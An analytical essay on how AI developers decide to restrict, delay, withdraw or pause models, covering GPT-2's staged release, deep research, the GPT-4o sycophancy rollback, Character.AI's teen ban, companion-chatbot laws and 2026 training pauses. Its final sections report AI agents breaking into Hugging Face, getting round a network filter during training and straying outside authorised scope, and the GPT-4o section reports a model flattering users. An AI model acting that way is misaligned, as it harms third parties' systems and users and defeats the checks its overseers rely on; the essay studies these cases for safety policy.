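Suppose a company gives 1,000 people a companion chatbot with a new long-term memory, and after a month none of them has come to serious harm. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 people among ten million users. To rule out a rate higher than it would accept, the company has to set that limit beforehand, then test enough people to show that the true rate is below it. If it succeeds, it can release the memory feature with ordinary monitoring.

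If a model fails a risk evaluation, releasing it may still be defensible when people can already get much the same thing elsewhere, although this argument lets the least careful company set the standard. The form of release also matters, because a company can quickly change a model it runs on its own servers but can't take back copies of published weights.

The developer then looks for the least restrictive measure that blocks a step in the threat model. A cap on messages would slow a propagandist who needs 100,000 of them, but it might not help a lonely user, who might never reach it. An age limit can protect teenagers from a companion app, but it won't stop a fraudster, who will enter an adult's date of birth.

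At least one of the people deciding should have the authority to stop the launch and nothing to gain from the launch going ahead. The group should also write down what would change their decision and when they will review it. Otherwise a temporary restriction can become permanent because nobody reviews it, and a release can continue until a newspaper reports a problem.

### Seven measures

The table lists the measures roughly from lightest to heaviest.

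| Measure | What it can block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Misuse that leaves a pattern across many messages | Someone may be harmed before the pattern appears |
| Changed behaviour, through training or the system prompt | Flattery, false claims to be human, help with fraud | The model may also refuse harmless requests |
| Limits by age or feature | Harm concentrated in one group or one kind of use | Age checks make mistakes, and some of those excluded were benefiting |
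| Limited access | Misuse in bulk by automated programs | Researchers and small companies are shut out too |
| Delay | Harm that one more test could detect | The delay achieves little if nobody runs the test |
| Withdrawal | Harm discovered after release | Users lose something they rely on, and published weights stay public |
| Pause in training | Harm during training, or abilities the developer can't yet control | Models already on sale stay in use |

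This ranking reflects how much each option burdens the developer. A 16-year-old whose closest confidant is a chatbot would lose access to it under an age limit, but she might never notice a pause in training.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which could continue a passage coherently for a page or more, though it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. The company feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. It therefore published only a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

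| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI knew or believed by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Its own samples and a list of feared misuses |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could probably train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Larger models were public, and no strong evidence of misuse had appeared |

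*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) says the stages were meant to allow time to analyze risks and benefits between releases. OpenAI used that time to get evidence from outside partners. In one group of readers surveyed by researchers at Cornell University, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would. In August, OpenAI announced the release of the third version and said in the same announcement that such results had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

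By November the Cornell researchers had credibility scores for three sizes of the model. The largest scored 6.91 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. OpenAI said the small gain over the August version, 0.19 points, made it more inclined to release the largest. But the gain over the May version was 0.84 points, more than four times as large.

The evidence couldn't rule out harm. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company thought a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use. The better argument for release was that other organisations had published larger models, so withholding this one no longer achieved much. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's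 finding, or malicious use of the version it was then releasing, might change its plan. It set no numerical threshold for either condition, and it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

People still disagree about whether the caution was justified. The feared wave of misuse didn't appear in those nine months of 2019, either because the model was too weak to be worth misusing or because the delay helped, and there is no way to test which. Staging at least suited a model whose weights OpenAI meant to publish, since OpenAI could stop between stages but couldn't recall weights it had already released.

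### Deep research and the missing API

In February 2025 OpenAI added a feature to ChatGPT called deep research, which searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with citations. The company didn't offer the model behind it through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rates the deep research model medium risk for persuasion, which allowed its release. Human raters preferred its arguments to those of Reddit users about 80% to 90% of the time. It did less well in games against GPT-4o, which it talked into paying in 36% of con-artist games and into saying the codeword in 24% of MakeMeSay games. o3-mini, which OpenAI had already released, succeeded in 62% of MakeMeSay games. Such games are weak evidence of how well a model persuades people, but these gave no sign that deep research added much to the persuasive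 ability already available.

OpenAI also argued that a propagandist would want something cheaper, faster and less wordy. But it said it was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion, because influence operations often involve repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which its tests didn't measure.

The case often serves as an example of a company restricting a model because of persuasion, but the evidence for that motive is uncertain. *What Is OpenAI's New Deep Research Feature?* (O'Sullivan, 2025) quotes a sentence from OpenAI's card in which the company said it would deploy the model only in ChatGPT "while we work to reconsider our approach to persuasion". The current card doesn't contain that sentence. OpenAI clearly kept the model out of the API and was rethinking its persuasion tests, but it is unclear whether it did the first because of the second.

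Whatever the reason, the restriction would have made one kind of misuse more expensive. O'Sullivan reports that subscribers paying $20 a month got ten deep research queries. A propagandist who wanted 100,000 individually researched messages in a month would have needed 10,000 such accounts, at a cost of $200,000. OpenAI argued that the model was unsuited to mass campaigns partly because of these low limits, so opening the API would have weakened its argument. However, the restriction did nothing to stop the propagandist from requesting one report and having a cheaper model rewrite it 100,000 times.

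The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports that developers later got access to versions based on o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had not specified in its card what test result would end its review of persuasion, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had resolved its doubts by then or had given developers access without resolving them.

### When users like the harmful version

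The clearest mistake among these cases was OpenAI's release of an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT two months later. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Before launch, automated tests had found no cause for concern, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to these concerns and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

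The numbers were less reassuring than they seemed because OpenAI's launch process did not test for sycophancy. The A/B test included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often reward a model that agrees with them, so the score could improve as sycophancy got worse. OpenAI had also added the same kind of rating to the update's training, so the test partly measured whether the model had learned what it had been rewarded for.

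An A/B test can also be too small to detect rare harms. If flattery leads one user in 10,000 to make a seriously damaging decision, a test on 20,000 people would include about two such users, and nobody would notice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so a full launch would affect about 50,000 of them.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this only because the model ran on its own servers.

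Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it had only indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B test results looked good. When testers raise a concern, a company could delay the launch by a week and build a test for that concern. This would answer the objection that experienced testers will always find something odd, so a company that stopped each time would release nothing. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If testers had objected to about half of them, the delays would have totalled two or three weeks.

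### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to invented characters. In October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for at most two hours a day, and the limit fell over time. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had faced several lawsuits accusing it of endangering children. The company said it would check ages with a new system and was working on other activities for teenagers, such as making videos and stories with the characters. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ban as in force from 25 November.

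The company gave an unusual explanation for removing the feature. Its statement, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), referred to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the harm comes from attachment or from hours spent with a character, it can occur even when every message is acceptable, so removing the feature can prevent harm that a filter would miss.

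Character.AI said that it had acted on news reports and on feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. These sources don't measure how many teenagers the chats harmed, and the lawsuits also gave the company a financial reason to act. But a developer doesn't need proof that harm is common to conclude that it can't rule out serious harm. The company had no good evidence for ruling it out, because four-week trials with adults provide little evidence about a 14-year-old who has used a companion for a year.

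About 10% of the app's 20 million users, or two million people, were expected to leave. If the age checks missed 10% of minors and wrongly classified 2% of adults as minors, 200,000 minors would still have open-ended chat, and 360,000 adults would lose it unless they proved their age. Stricter checks would catch more minors, but would probably exclude more adults or require more of them to give identity documents to an app in which they discuss private matters.

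### What people lose

Some of those two million were probably better off with the app. Trials with adults have found that an AI companion can relieve loneliness, at least for a while, and some young adults with AI partners said they had gained social skills. A shy teenager might have used a character to rehearse a difficult conversation with her father, which she can't do with a video-making tool. Someone who thinks of a character as a friend also loses that friend, even if they can use another app.

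Users may also move to a riskier app. Suppose 30% of the two million move to one where the risk to each user is twice as high. Total harm among the two million would fall by 40% if the other 70% came to no harm elsewhere. If the new app were four times as risky, total harm would rise by 20%. A company can't control what its competitors offer, but a regulator can reduce this problem by setting the same rules for every app.

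A company that ends a service can reduce the harm to users by giving notice, letting them save their conversations and directing anyone in distress to a human being. Character.AI gave just under four weeks' notice, and its shrinking daily limit let users taper off. It is unclear whether tapering hurts less than a sudden stop. A company could study this by randomly assigning the length of the notice period, then asking users how they were doing a month later.

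Adults have a stronger claim to decide for themselves, so a developer should usually try changing the model's behaviour before closing a service to them. For example, the developer could stop a companion chatbot from pleading with users to stay without changing its memory or personality. Users might still object that the character had changed, but most of what they valued would remain.

### Companion-chatbot laws

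California had already restricted how companies offer such products. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) shows that the governor approved the companion-chatbot law on 13 October 2025, 16 days before Character.AI's announcement. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, most of the law's requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, and annual reporting begins on 1 July 2027.

California's companion chatbot law applies to a product because of what it can do, without proof that it has harmed its users or that the underlying model is unusually persuasive. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses and are capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Anyone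 who offers such a system to people in California is an operator with duties under the law. Chatbots used only for customer service or business operations are exempt.

This trigger is easier to apply to an app sold as a virtual girlfriend than to a general assistant. An assistant that remembers a user's divorce and asks how she is coping seems capable of meeting a social need, even if its maker markets it for spreadsheet work. A court may eventually have to decide, since the law allows civil claims.

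The duty to disclose applies under separate conditions. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended that September, says operators must reveal that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human. They must always tell users they know to be minors. A company could check the first condition with a version of the Turing test, as long as the test uses the company's own product and system prompt.

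Disclosure addresses impersonation but does little about reliance, since most users of companion chatbots already know they are talking to an AI. The analysis also lists emotional manipulation and chatbots' responses to self-harm and suicidal thoughts as concerns behind the bill. For these, the required safety protocol matters more than disclosure, and evaluators could test it with scripted multi-turn conversations. The law is much less restrictive than Character.AI's own action, because it lets minors keep using companions while placing added duties on operators.

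China's rules on humanlike interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before that, ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to switch off features that let users create humanlike agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). These rules also apply based on the type of service rather than a measured effect on users. A large company that earns little from a feature may find it cheaper to remove it than to comply, and users then lose more than the law requires.

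### The pauses of 2026

A pause in training, the heaviest measure, came into use in 2026 for reasons other than conversational or creative ability. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

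In September OpenAI went further and paused most training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the pause to an agent that got round a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites.

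Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), says OpenAI also dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

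The companies paused because models were acting outside their limits, sometimes on other people's computers. In several cases the danger arose during testing or training, before any customer was involved. None of the reported triggers was a model's ability to persuade people, keep them company or write well. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the testing organisation METR, but with one another.

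Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had pledged to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. The objection is that companies in a close race will rarely have a significant lead, so the condition may almost never be met.

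Anthropic's partial pause that summer shows that a company can still pause without a pledge to do so, but outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to the pledge it dropped. The old pledge would probably have made little difference for persuasion, since the October 2024 version of the policy set no threshold for persuasion.

### Whether a pause suits gradual harm

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions to OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion through usage rules and monitoring. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought this reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be a serious danger to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments.

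Radsch's point can be extended into an argument for pausing. Gradual harm is hard to see as it happens, and by the time a developer has measured it, millions of people may depend on the product. Withdrawing it then hurts the people the developer wants to protect. Stopping earlier mainly causes delay. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn she was worried about companies giving risks a lower priority just as their systems come close to posing them. A firm commitment to pause would make it harder for companies to do this.

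The first argument against a pause in training is that it does nothing about harm to people who already use a product. If Character.AI had stopped training new models in October 2025, two million minors would have gone on talking to the old ones. The second is that the same model can be harmless in a bank's app and harmful as a companion, so a pause would delay both uses to deal with one. The third is that a two-week pause is far too short to learn about an effect that takes six months to appear.

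On balance, the second argument is stronger for most of the harms considered here. An exception is harm that comes from the training itself, for example when a company rewards a model for keeping users in conversation or for changing their opinions. The company can then stop using that reward and continue the rest of its training. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings suggests that such a reward can do harm even when nobody intends it.

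The difficulty of testing a model before release is a reason to launch it slowly rather than rely on monitoring alone. Suppose OpenAI asks for volunteers, then gives a new version of ChatGPT to a random 5 million of them and keeps another 5 million on the old one for three months. In that time, 10 in every 10,000 people on the old version develop a serious reliance on the chatbot, compared with 11 in every 10,000 on the new one. OpenAI would count about 5,000 cases in the first group and 5,500 in the second, a gap too large to be chance. The new version would have harmed about 500 more people than the old one by then, compared with 50,000 more if all 500 million users had received it at once.
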